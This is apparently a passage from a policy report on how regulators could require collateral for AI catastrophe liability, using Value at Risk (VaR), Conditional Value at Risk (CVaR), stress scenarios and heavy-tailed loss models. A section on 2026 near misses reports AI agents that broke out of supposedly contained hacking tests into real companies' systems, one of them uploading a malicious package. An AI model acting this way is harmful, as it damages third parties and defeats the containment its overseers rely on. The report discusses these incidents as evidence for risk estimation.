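An incident that crosses the statutory threshold doesn't automatically make the developer liable. The amended RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over violations and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. For collateral, the threshold is therefore most useful for excluding small incidents. When an incident exceeds it, the account should cover the injuries, property damage and lost income for which the developer is liable, from the first dollar. If the account paid only the excess over $1 billion, the victims of a $1.2 billion incident would share $200 million.

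### How long the exposure lasts

An AI developer's possible liabilities have no market price, so variation margin can't be paid daily, and a regulator can only reassess the exposure from time to time. Under the Basel Committee's rule for variation margin paid less often than daily, a yearly reassessment would imply a horizon of slightly more than a year.

More frequent reassessment is possible. Large developers normally have to send California a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, and the amended RAISE Act has a similar rule for New York. But these summaries cover only risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and neither law requires an estimate in dollars. A new estimate is also not the same as variation margin, because it changes the amount of collateral without paying for any harm already done.

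The nearest equivalent to closing out a trade is withdrawing the model. That works if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but if someone has copied its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. Biological harm can also continue, since an infection may keep spreading after the laboratory has closed.

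Court claims add further delay. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in 2027 and use them in an attack in 2029, and the victims win their case in 2033. If the developer stopped offering the model in 2028 and the collateral covers only models on sale, there may be no collateral left for these victims. Each yearly estimate should therefore include every model that could still do harm, and the account has to stay open well beyond the year of an incident.

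The horizon can differ between kinds of harm. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which sets capital for banks' trading losses, uses a horizon of 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 20 days for those of small ones and up to 120 days for some credit risks. An AI regulator could use a horizon of one year for attacks through a model that the developer can switch off and several years for attacks using copied weights.

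### The illustrative developer

Consider an invented developer whose models cause an incident with losses above $1 billion once every 20 years on average. Assume that incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, and ignore smaller ones. The chance of at least one incident in t years is:

1 − e^(−t/20)

The chance of an incident over ten days is about 0.14%. Because this is below 1%, the developer's 99% VaR is zero, and a regulator who copied the derivatives rule exactly would collect no margin. The VaR stays at zero until the horizon reaches about 73 days, when the chance of an incident rises to 1%.

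Over a year, the chance of an incident is about 5%, so the 99% VaR is more than $1 billion. The exact figure depends on how incidents vary in size. Since 5% of years have an incident and only 1% have losses above the VaR, about one incident in five would cost more than the collateral. A bank has some gain or loss in almost every ten-day period, and its margin covers 99% of those periods, whereas this developer's 99% includes the 95 years in every 100 that have no loss.

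If incidents were ten times rarer, at one every 200 years, the chance of one in any given year would be about 0.5%, and the one-year 99% VaR would be zero whether the incident cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. This is because 99% VaR does not depend on the size of any loss less likely than 1%.

The cut-off is about one incident every 100 years on average. A developer with one incident every 95 years would have to post at least $1 billion, while one with an incident every 105 years would post nothing. No data could distinguish the two rates, so developers near the cut-off would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

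Banks face a similar problem with credit derivatives, because a borrower can be solvent one day and bankrupt the next. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls this risk "jump-to-default".

### Ways to cover rarer incidents

A regulator could lengthen the horizon, raise the confidence level, replace VaR with CVaR or require the collateral to cover a specific disaster (a stress scenario). The table compares these options for an incident that happens once every 200 years and always costs $50 billion.

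| Method | Collateral |
|---|---|
| 99% VaR, ten days | $0 |
| 99% VaR, one year | $0 |
| 99% VaR, ten years | $50 billion |
| 99.9% VaR, one year | $50 billion |
| 99% CVaR, one year | $25 billion |
| 97.5% CVaR, one year | $10 billion |
| Stress scenario based on this incident | $50 billion |

Ten years at 99% and one year at 99.9% give the same answer because a 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 1% over ten years. The ten-year horizon suits copied weights, which can cause harm for years, but it requires the regulator to assume that the risk will stay constant for a decade while new models appear every few months. The one-year horizon lets the regulator revise the estimate every year, but its 99.9% confidence level sets the cut-off at an incident expected about once every 1,000 years, and nobody can check a claim that an incident is that rare.

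Both of these VaR figures would also stay at $50 billion if the developer halved its risk to one incident every 400 years, so the improvement would not reduce the collateral required under either one.

CVaR does reward it. The 99% CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, about half of which contain this incident and half of which contain no loss. For an incident this rare, there is a shortcut:

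CVaR = average yearly loss ÷ 1% = $250 million ÷ 0.01 = $25 billion

Halving the chance of an incident would halve the CVaR to $12.5 billion. A larger possible loss would raise it in proportion.

The Basel Committee uses CVaR at 97.5% in its capital rules for trading losses. For losses that follow a bell curve, this gives almost the same figure as 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.33). For the rare AI incident, however, it gives only $10 billion. An AI regulator should therefore check what the 97.5% level would produce before copying it from banking.

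Collateral set at CVaR would still cover only half of the victims' claims here. CVaR also depends on the average size of the largest losses, for which a regulator has the least evidence.

A stress scenario needs less information about probability, and the public can see exactly what it covers. Banks already use stress scenarios for risks with too little price data to model. Under the Basel Committee's rules, the scenario must be at least as cautious as the 97.5% CVaR used for other risks. A bank that can't produce a scenario its supervisor accepts must use the maximum possible loss.

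Requiring collateral equal to the maximum possible loss works for a bond, whose buyer can lose no more than the bond is worth. The maximum loss from an engineered pandemic could exceed the assets of any company, so an AI regulator would have to base the requirement on a smaller disaster. Choosing that disaster would take judgment rather than a formula, and developers would lobby over the choice.

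The best choice for AI is probably a one-year 99% CVaR with a stress scenario as the minimum. The CVaR lowers the collateral requirement when developers reduce risk, and the minimum protects victims if the estimated frequency is too low. For instance, if a developer persuaded the regulator that the $50 billion incident happens once every 2,000 years, the CVaR alone would fall to $2.5 billion.

### Adding up different kinds of catastrophe

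Under the no-offset rule from derivatives, an AI regulator would calculate collateral separately for each peril (cause of loss) and add the results. Suppose the illustrative developer faces three perils that together cause one incident every 20 years and, for simplicity, that every incident from a given peril costs the same amount.

| Peril | Average frequency | Cost per incident | One-year 99% VaR | One-year 99% CVaR |
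|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Once in 40 years | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Autonomous action | Once in 50 years | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Biological misuse | Once in 200 years | $50 billion | $0 | $25 billion |
| Sum | | | $7 billion | $32 billion |

Biological misuse accounts for more than half of the developer's average yearly loss but adds nothing to the VaR total.

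Adding up separate VaRs makes margin more cautious for derivatives, but for AI perils it can produce less collateral than treating them as one risk. If each of three perils caused an incident once every 150 years, each would have a VaR of zero, and so would the sum. The chance of at least one incident would be about 2% a year, though, so the three together would have a VaR above zero.

CVaR doesn't have this flaw. If the three perils in the table are independent, their combined CVaR is about $28 billion, and adding their separate CVaRs would require the developer to post another $4 billion. The Basel Committee's trading rules use the average of the combined figure and the sum, which would be $30 billion here. These amounts are close because biological misuse accounts for most of each one. Using the sum thus requires little extra collateral, and it protects against the possibility that the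 perils are connected, as they would be if one stolen model helped with both a cyberattack and a biological attack.

The regulator would need to define perils that don't overlap. A model that escapes its developer's control and then carries out a cyberattack fits two of the categories in SB 53. Counting that incident under both would overstate the collateral, so each incident should belong to only one peril. Firms using ISDA's margin model similarly assign each derivative to one product class.

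### Parent companies and subsidiaries

A developer could exploit the same flaw in VaR by splitting its models among subsidiaries. If it had three, each averaging one incident every 150 years, none would have to post any collateral. The consolidated-group rule for derivatives suggests preventing this by calculating the exposure for all the group's models together.

A group calculation doesn't by itself give victims access to the parent's money. In February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI and kept it as a wholly owned subsidiary. The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) says this structure keeps xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from those of SpaceX. In Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*, the corporate lawyer Gary Simon says more cautiously that a subsidiary's earlier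 liabilities do not "necessarily" pass to its new parent. Companies often use this structure for tax and legal reasons, so it is not evidence that SpaceX expects a catastrophe. But although the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, victims of an xAI model might be able to claim only against the subsidiary.

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but doesn't make those affiliates liable for the developer's debts. A collateral rule would have to require the developer's parent company to post the collateral or give the developer enough money to post it.

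The regulator also needs to know who belongs to the group. The Basel Committee warns that the supervisor of a subsidiary can't check a group-wide limit alone and must get information from the parent's home supervisor. New York will have some of that information from January 2027, when the amended RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to disclose their main owners. A developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5% if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, but only owners of 50% or more if it is publicly traded.

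## Estimating how often AI catastrophes happen and how much they cost

The illustrative developer's incident rates and costs are invented. An insurer that wanted real ones would usually begin by separating frequency, the number of loss events in a year, from severity, the cost of each event. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) describes this split as a common first step in insurance mathematics. A liability insurer also needs to know what share of the loss its customer will legally owe. The average yearly liability is then:

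Incidents per year × average loss per incident × share owed

If an incident happens once every 20 years on average, the average loss is $8 billion, and the liable party owes a quarter of the loss, the expected liability is $100 million a year.

An average annual liability isn't enough to calculate VaR or CVaR, so the insurer simulates many possible years, perhaps 100,000. For each year, a computer draws a random number of incidents, then draws a loss for each incident and the share of that loss owed, and adds up the liabilities. With 100,000 simulated years, the 99% CVaR is the average liability in the worst 1,000.

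Errors in the three inputs multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the average liability could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The inputs may also be correlated. A more capable model might cause incidents more often and make each one worse, and if the frequency and the cost per incident both doubled, the average yearly loss would quadruple.

Insurers of natural catastrophes can check their assumptions against long records. They often assume that disasters strike independently at a constant average rate, which implies that the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) tests this for floods, bushfires, cyclones and other hazards and finds ratios of variance to mean between 0.97 and 1.14, close enough to 1 to keep the assumption. Assumptions about severity are harder to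 check. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) fits three standard distributions to catastrophe losses, but the data are not enough to choose between them.

Nobody can run either test for AI catastrophes, which may not strike independently anyway.

### What four years without a catastrophe prove

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has been in widespread use for about four years without one.

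If incidents occur at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

After four years, the bound is 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. That is 15 times the illustrative developer's rate. The record rules out very frequent catastrophes and says almost nothing about rare ones:

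| True average frequency | Chance of four years without an incident |
|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 14% |
| Once in 20 years | 82% |
| Once in 100 years | 96% |
| Once in 200 years | 98% |

Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that incident rates of once in 20 years and once in 200 years are equally likely. After four years without an incident, it should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 54%. It would take 300 years without an incident to bring the upper bound on the rate down to once in 100 years, where the one-year 99% VaR falls to zero.

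Pooling several developers' records helps a little. Five developers with the same risk would have 20 developer-years between them, and the bound for each would fall to 0.15 incidents a year, or about one every seven years. But developers use similar training methods and could share flaws, so those 20 developer-years would contain less information than 20 independent ones.

### Incident databases, lawsuits and settlements

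Smaller losses are common enough to count. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined public incident databases, litigation data and companies' own safety disclosures into an index of AI incidents. From 2023 to 2025, the index roughly doubled each year while a similar index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The researchers caution that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. For collateral, the total number of incidents, which roughly quadrupled, matters more than the rate per use.

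Individual losses seem to be growing too. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing over false claims in Google's AI search feature, which had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some pending wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% on the year before. However, the number of suits is a poor guide to losses because many cases settle privately or take years to resolve.

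The databases have other problems. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that developers tend to publicize successes rather than failures and that investigators often can't tell how much an AI system contributed to an attack. Standard lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it.

Damage estimates also vary widely between sources. Trout and colleagues put total losses from cyberattacks in the tens of trillions of dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate in the hundreds of billions for cybercrime. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, but a regulator that picked the wrong one could be off by a factor of 100 even before adjusting for AI.

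*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits severity distributions directly to the errors of 21 language models, graded on a fixed scale. For 17 of the models, errors become less frequent more slowly as severity increases than an exponential curve would predict. This is limited evidence of a heavy tail, because the scale has a maximum and doesn't measure dollars, so the results can't show how large the worst losses might be.

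Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that a developer can owe more than $1 billion without anyone being physically hurt. But the claims were about pirated books rather than anything a model did, so the amount is little help in estimating the cost of a cyberattack or an epidemic. The frequency estimate also depends heavily on what the regulator counts. If the settlement counted as a billion-dollar incident, the four-year record would contain one event instead of none, and the upper bound on frequency would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

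### The 2026 intrusions as near misses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests that should have been contained, though the known losses were small. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four such cases. The company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

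Near misses can help estimate how often catastrophes happen because they are more common than catastrophes. The regulator multiplies the number of near misses by the chance that one of them would have become a catastrophe. Ten intrusions a year would lead to a catastrophe every 10 years on average if the chance of escalation were 1 in 100, and every 1,000 years if it were 1 in 10,000. No data exist for choosing between those chances.

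The number of intrusions is also uncertain, since it includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. These intrusions happened during hacking exercises, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use but better evidence about containment. An assessor in early 2026 might have thought a failure to isolate a hacking test was very unlikely, yet it happened at three leading developers within months.

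### Old data and more capable models

Even a perfect record would describe models that developers have since replaced. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks, by the time of the report.

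Derivatives margin models give up to five years of data equal weight, which makes sense if markets behave today much as they did four years ago. But more than half of the four-year AI record dates from before March 2025. The collateral must also cover the coming year, when the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold if METR's trend continued.

A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. Safeguards may also improve, and the damage depends on what attackers try and how well their targets defend themselves. The rate of catastrophes could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed level. If it had doubled every year, the four years without a catastrophe would count as only 1.875 years at the latest rate (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛), and the upper bound on that rate would be 1.6 a year instead of 0.75. If the doubling continued, the bound for the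 coming year would be 3.2.

A regulator could give recent data more weight, but its estimates would then rest on even less data. Insurers usually respond to a new risk by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because they expect loss data to go out of date within months.

### Scenarios and step-by-step models

Past technology failures give a rough idea of how much an AI catastrophe could cost. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, at tens of billions. Neither was an AI incident, but an AI-assisted attack could disrupt the same kinds of systems.

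Insurers already build cyber catastrophe scenarios from such events. For example, the Lloyd's insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled the failure of a large cloud provider. Few equivalent scenarios exist for AI so far. Trout and colleagues want modellers to produce them with loss estimates, including the losses expected once in 100 years and once in 250 years.

They also sketch a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage that leads to several trillion dollars of lost US output, as businesses abandon AI and insurers withdraw cover. Courts seldom make a company pay for a general economic slowdown, so a regulator that included the lost output would demand far more collateral than the developer could owe. Contracts further reduce what the developer owes. Allen notes that AI vendors cap their liability to business customers, who bear the rest.

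Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a disaster will happen, without needing data on past ones, by breaking it into steps. Engineers developed it for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 1-in-10 chance each year of stealing a model's weights, a 1-in-10 chance of then attempting a biological attack and a 1-in-10 chance of succeeding. Multiplying the three gives an average of one successful attack every 1,000 years.

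That calculation is wrong if the steps are connected. Thieves skilled enough to steal the weights may also be better than average at using them. If that makes the later chances 1 in 3, the attack happens about once every 90 years. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which modellers can rarely justify. Estimating the connections is hard because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

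#### Estimates in broad bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid false precision by asking assessors to choose bands instead of exact figures. Each likelihood band is ten times as high as the one below. There are six severity bands, which start at these levels:

| Severity | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
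| Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant to be $400 billion) |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion is probably a misprint, because most of the other bands value a death at $10 million, and 40,000 deaths would then come to $400 billion.

Bands this wide reflect the uncertainty, but they don't determine an amount of collateral. For example, a severe incident has an estimated cost of $7 billion to $400 billion and a yearly likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At the low end of both bands, the one-year 99% CVaR is $700 million. At the high end, it is $400 billion, or $40 billion if the printed figure is right.

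Under this method, assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and adopt the highest reasonable estimate. This suits a requirement meant to protect the public, though developers would dispute which estimates are reasonable.

#### A model that produces dollar figures

Murray and colleagues attempted something more exact for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their work applies the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to nine types of attack. For each type, the yearly damage is:

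Number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first used case studies and data on past attacks to estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated damage.

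The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack. The nine discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the full set of scenarios, the team got estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

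Even if their results were right, they would need further work before a regulator could use them to set collateral. The model estimates average yearly damage, and the spread around that average reflects the experts' uncertainty about it, not how much damage varies from year to year. The top 1% of that spread is therefore not a 99% CVaR. The team also chose distributions with a fixed maximum to exclude impossible values, but this rules out the extreme losses that collateral is mainly meant to cover. Finally, the model estimates the damage done by everyone who misuses AI, so the regulator would have to divide it among developers.

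### Who holds the information

Developers have the best data because their logs show what a model did, which safeguards failed and how close a failure came to causing harm. But each developer sees only its own systems. Academic databases cover the whole industry but rely on public reports. Some failures leave no obvious sign, because an agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

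A developer has reason to keep a near miss quiet, because disclosure could damage its reputation, help someone suing it or attract regulators. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will ever persuade developers to reveal damaging near misses, and think governments will have to require some disclosure.

Trout writes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

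A collateral rule could make developers even less willing to report near misses. If each report raised a developer's estimated catastrophe frequency, an honest developer would have to post more collateral than a secretive one. A regulator could weaken this incentive by using near misses only to estimate the risk for the industry as a whole, while charging individual developers more for hiding them. One precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme run by NASA that protects the privacy of those who report. Allen proposes a similar AI database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

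### Why insurers are retreating, and why a regulator should estimate anyway

Many insurers have concluded that they can't price AI risk. Allen reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Specialist AI policies cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy only about $300 million of cover.

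According to Allen, generative AI outright fails three of the nine standard criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. Insurers can't estimate how often losses will occur or put a limit on the largest one, and they know much less about the risk than their customers do.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could lead thousands of policyholders to file claims at once. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

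Insurers' retreat is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because an insurer may sensibly refuse any risk it can't measure. The public can't refuse the risk, and it bears the uncovered loss whether or not anyone has estimated it. A regulator that requires no collateral because it lacks data is in effect using an estimate of zero.

Trout argues that the lack of data is a poor objection because every new risk starts without a loss history and developers can stress-test AI systems cheaply. He points to nuclear power in the 1970s, when insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years. Their estimate proved roughly right, while a government report of the time had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. For an incident costing $50 billion, the 99% CVaR would be $12.5 billion at the insurers' rate and $250 million at the government's.

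The nuclear case shows that informed judgment can estimate frequency to within a factor of ten. But it is only one success, and it did not cover the size of the worst loss. Reactors also changed far more slowly than AI models do. Trout has an interest in the conclusion because he works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he did this research before joining the company.

For now, expert judgment is the main way to estimate these risks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of unprecedented AI risks must rely on it heavily, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some risks at power plants. Written estimates also let critics identify the number they dispute. A developer that considers its collateral requirement too high would have to say whether it disputes the chance of theft, the chance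 of misuse or the cost.

A regulator should commission estimates from several teams that use different models. It can have somewhat more confidence in estimates that roughly agree, and should investigate the assumptions behind any large differences. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods probably give a lower bound, because they model only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. The regulator should therefore choose from the upper part of the range of estimates. It should also commission new estimates whenever a developer releases a much more capable model, without waiting for the annual review.

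## Calculating the requirement, and how heavy tails break it

Once a regulator has estimated the frequency and severity of incidents, it must turn those estimates into an amount of collateral. The illustrative developer averages one incident above $1 billion every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year. The calculation also needs a distribution for the size of those incidents, and the choice of distribution matters more than any other input.

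For simplicity, assume the developer owes the whole of each loss. If it always owed a quarter, every amount below would be a quarter as large.

### The tail index

Statisticians often model catastrophe losses with the Pareto distribution. For incidents that cost at least $1 billion, the chance that one costs more than x billion dollars is:

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α

Here α (alpha) is the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly large losses become rare.

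| | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median incident | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 1% | 8% | 16% |
| Chance of more than $100 billion | 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chance of more than $1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The median incident differs by only $1 billion between the lightest tail and the heaviest, but an incident above $100 billion is about 250 times as likely under the heaviest. A regulator who had seen a few ordinary incidents would have little idea which tail applied.

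Nobody has measured alpha for AI catastrophes. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates for other kinds of loss:

| Type of loss | Estimated alpha |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some wind catastrophes | About 0.7 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures | 0.7 to 1.2 |

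Chen and Wang chose these examples to show that very heavy tails occur in practice, so the list isn't a fair sample of all risks. But cyberattacks are among the most likely AI catastrophes, and their estimated alpha is lower than all three values used here.

### Calculating VaR

The chance that the developer has an incident costing more than x billion dollars in a given year is roughly the yearly rate times the chance that an incident is that large:

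P(yearly loss > x) ≈ 0.05 ÷ x^α

The 99% VaR is the value of x that makes this chance 1%. Solving for x gives a formula that works for any rate and confidence level, in billions of dollars:

VaR ≈ (rate ÷ (1 − confidence level))^(1/α)

At 99%, the fraction in the brackets is 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5. If alpha is 2, the VaR is the square root of 5, or about $2.2 billion. If alpha is 0.8, it is 5 to the power of 1.25, or about $7.5 billion.

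The formula ignores years in which several smaller incidents add up to more than x. This makes little difference when losses have heavy tails, because a very large yearly total then almost always comes from one very large loss, as Böcker and Klüppelberg explain in *Operational VaR*. They compared the approximation with simulations and found that it worked best for the heaviest tails. For this developer, a full calculation with an alpha of 2 gives $2.3 billion instead of the formula's $2.2 billion.

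At very high confidence levels, only the average number of incidents affects the result, so a regulator doesn't need to model whether incidents cluster. The average must be accurate, though, because doubling the rate multiplies the VaR by 1.4 if alpha is 2 and by 2.4 if alpha is 0.8. At 0.75 incidents a year, the upper bound from the four-year record, the 99% VaR for an alpha of 0.8 would be about $220 billion.

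Lengthening the horizon also raises the VaR more when the tail is heavier, because the VaR grows with time to the power of 1/α. When α is 2, this is the square-root rule that derivatives traders use, and extending the horizon from one year to five multiplies the VaR by 2.2. When α is 0.8, the same extension multiplies it by 7.5.

### Calculating CVaR

A Pareto tail has the same shape wherever it starts. Of the incidents above $1 billion, some fraction cost more than $2 billion, and the same fraction of incidents above $10 billion cost more than $20 billion. The average of all losses above any starting point is therefore a fixed multiple of that starting point, which gives:

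CVaR = VaR × α ÷ (α − 1), if alpha is above 1

Böcker, in *Operational risk*, gives a similar expression for a more general version of the Pareto distribution. The three cases for the illustrative developer are:

| Alpha | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.2 billion | $7.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1.1 | $4.3 billion | $35 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 0.8 | $7.5 billion | $133 billion | Infinite |

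A spreadsheet that applied the CVaR formula to an alpha of 0.8 would return minus $30 billion. That result is meaningless because the average the formula is meant to calculate is infinite.

The 99% VaR only roughly triples between the top row and the bottom, because it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the 99th percentile. If alpha is 0.8 and an incident costs more than the $7.5 billion of collateral, it has an even chance of costing more than $18 billion, which would leave victims over $10 billion short.

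Moving from 99% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the requirement by 1.8 if alpha is 4, a value more typical of financial markets, by 3.2 if alpha is 2, and by almost 18 if alpha is 0.8. A regulator who picks a slightly wrong confidence level therefore makes a modest error when setting derivatives margin, but could set AI collateral wrong by more than $100 billion.

### Estimating alpha from 20 losses

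Suppose that the regulator somehow had records of 20 incidents above $1 billion. The illustrative developer would take about 400 years to produce them.

The usual way to estimate alpha is the Hill estimator. With a known minimum of $1 billion, it is:

α = number of losses ÷ sum of ln(loss ÷ $1 billion)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For three losses of $1.2 billion, $2 billion and $8 billion, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.69 and 2.08, and the estimate is 3 ÷ 2.95, or about 1.0.

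If the 20 losses give an estimate of 1.2, its standard error is roughly 1.2 ÷ √20, or 0.27. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.67 to 1.73.

| Alpha | 99.9% VaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (top of the interval) | About $10 billion | About $6 billion |
| 1.2 (estimate) | About $26 billion | About $23 billion |
| 0.67 (bottom of the interval) | About $330 billion | Infinite |

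The developer's experts could defend a requirement of $10 billion and the regulator's experts could defend $330 billion, using the same data and model. If the true tail index, alpha, were 1.2, it would take about 140 losses to raise the lower end of the confidence interval to 1, and a single developer would take about 2,800 years to have that many.

One new loss can also change the result greatly. If the next incident cost $500 billion, the estimate of alpha would fall from 1.2 to 0.92, the 99.9% VaR would rise from $26 billion to $71 billion, and the 99% CVaR would go from $23 billion to infinity. *Robust quantification of the exposure to operational risk* describes the same instability in banks' models, where including or excluding a single extreme loss can greatly change the estimate, and there is too little data to choose between models that produce very different estimates.

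This assumes that losses exactly follow a Pareto distribution from $1 billion upwards. In practice, the distribution may fit only the very largest losses. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of a data set, so 20 usable losses would require a record of 400 to 2,000 losses. For some data, the estimate never stabilises, however many of the largest losses the analyst includes.

*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that when tails are heavy, the error in CVaR is typically much larger than the error in VaR. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) says that with N observations from a Pareto distribution, an analyst can't generally estimate the average loss in a tail whose probability is below some constant divided by N. This is a best case because it assumes the Pareto model is correct.

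Expert judgment can replace the missing data, but it doesn't remove the sensitivity. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting with a known distribution for a similar non-AI system and adding a small chance of an extreme failure from a Pareto-type tail. Experts choose both the chance and the heaviness of the tail. Choosing an alpha of 0.8 instead of 2 would raise the illustrative developer's 99.9% VaR from $7 billion to $133 billion.

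Böcker and Klüppelberg suggest asking an experienced manager for the most likely size of next year's largest loss, then multiplying it by a factor that depends on alpha. At 99.9% confidence, the factor is 524 for an alpha of 1.2 and 15,496 for an alpha of 0.8. A guess of $1 million would become either $524 million or $15.5 billion. The method also works only when losses are frequent. The illustrative developer's most likely largest loss next year is zero, so the method would give an estimate of zero for any alpha.

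### When the average loss is infinite

We can see how an average can be infinite by dividing the possible losses into bands that double in size, such as $1–2 billion, $2–4 billion, $4–8 billion and so on. Each band adds its average loss multiplied by its probability to the overall average. If alpha is 2, each band adds half as much as the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. If alpha is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. If alpha is 0.8, each band adds 15% more than the one before.

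At an alpha of 1.1, each band contributes only 7% less than the previous one. The total is finite, but it depends heavily on bands of losses far larger than any in history.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem. If alpha is 0.8, a simulation of 100,000 years will produce about 5,000 incidents, and the largest will typically cost around $42 trillion. It alone would add $42 billion to the simulated 99% CVaR, which is the average of the worst 1,000 years. In a simulation of a million years, the largest incident would typically add about $75 billion. The average keeps climbing as the simulation gets longer, whereas the law of large numbers would normally make it more accurate.

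An infinite CVaR also can't be used to reward safety. If the developer halved its incident rate, its 99% VaR would fall from $7.5 billion to $3.1 billion, but its CVaR would stay infinite. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) makes the general point that someone who assigns infinite risk to every option has no reason to prefer one to another.

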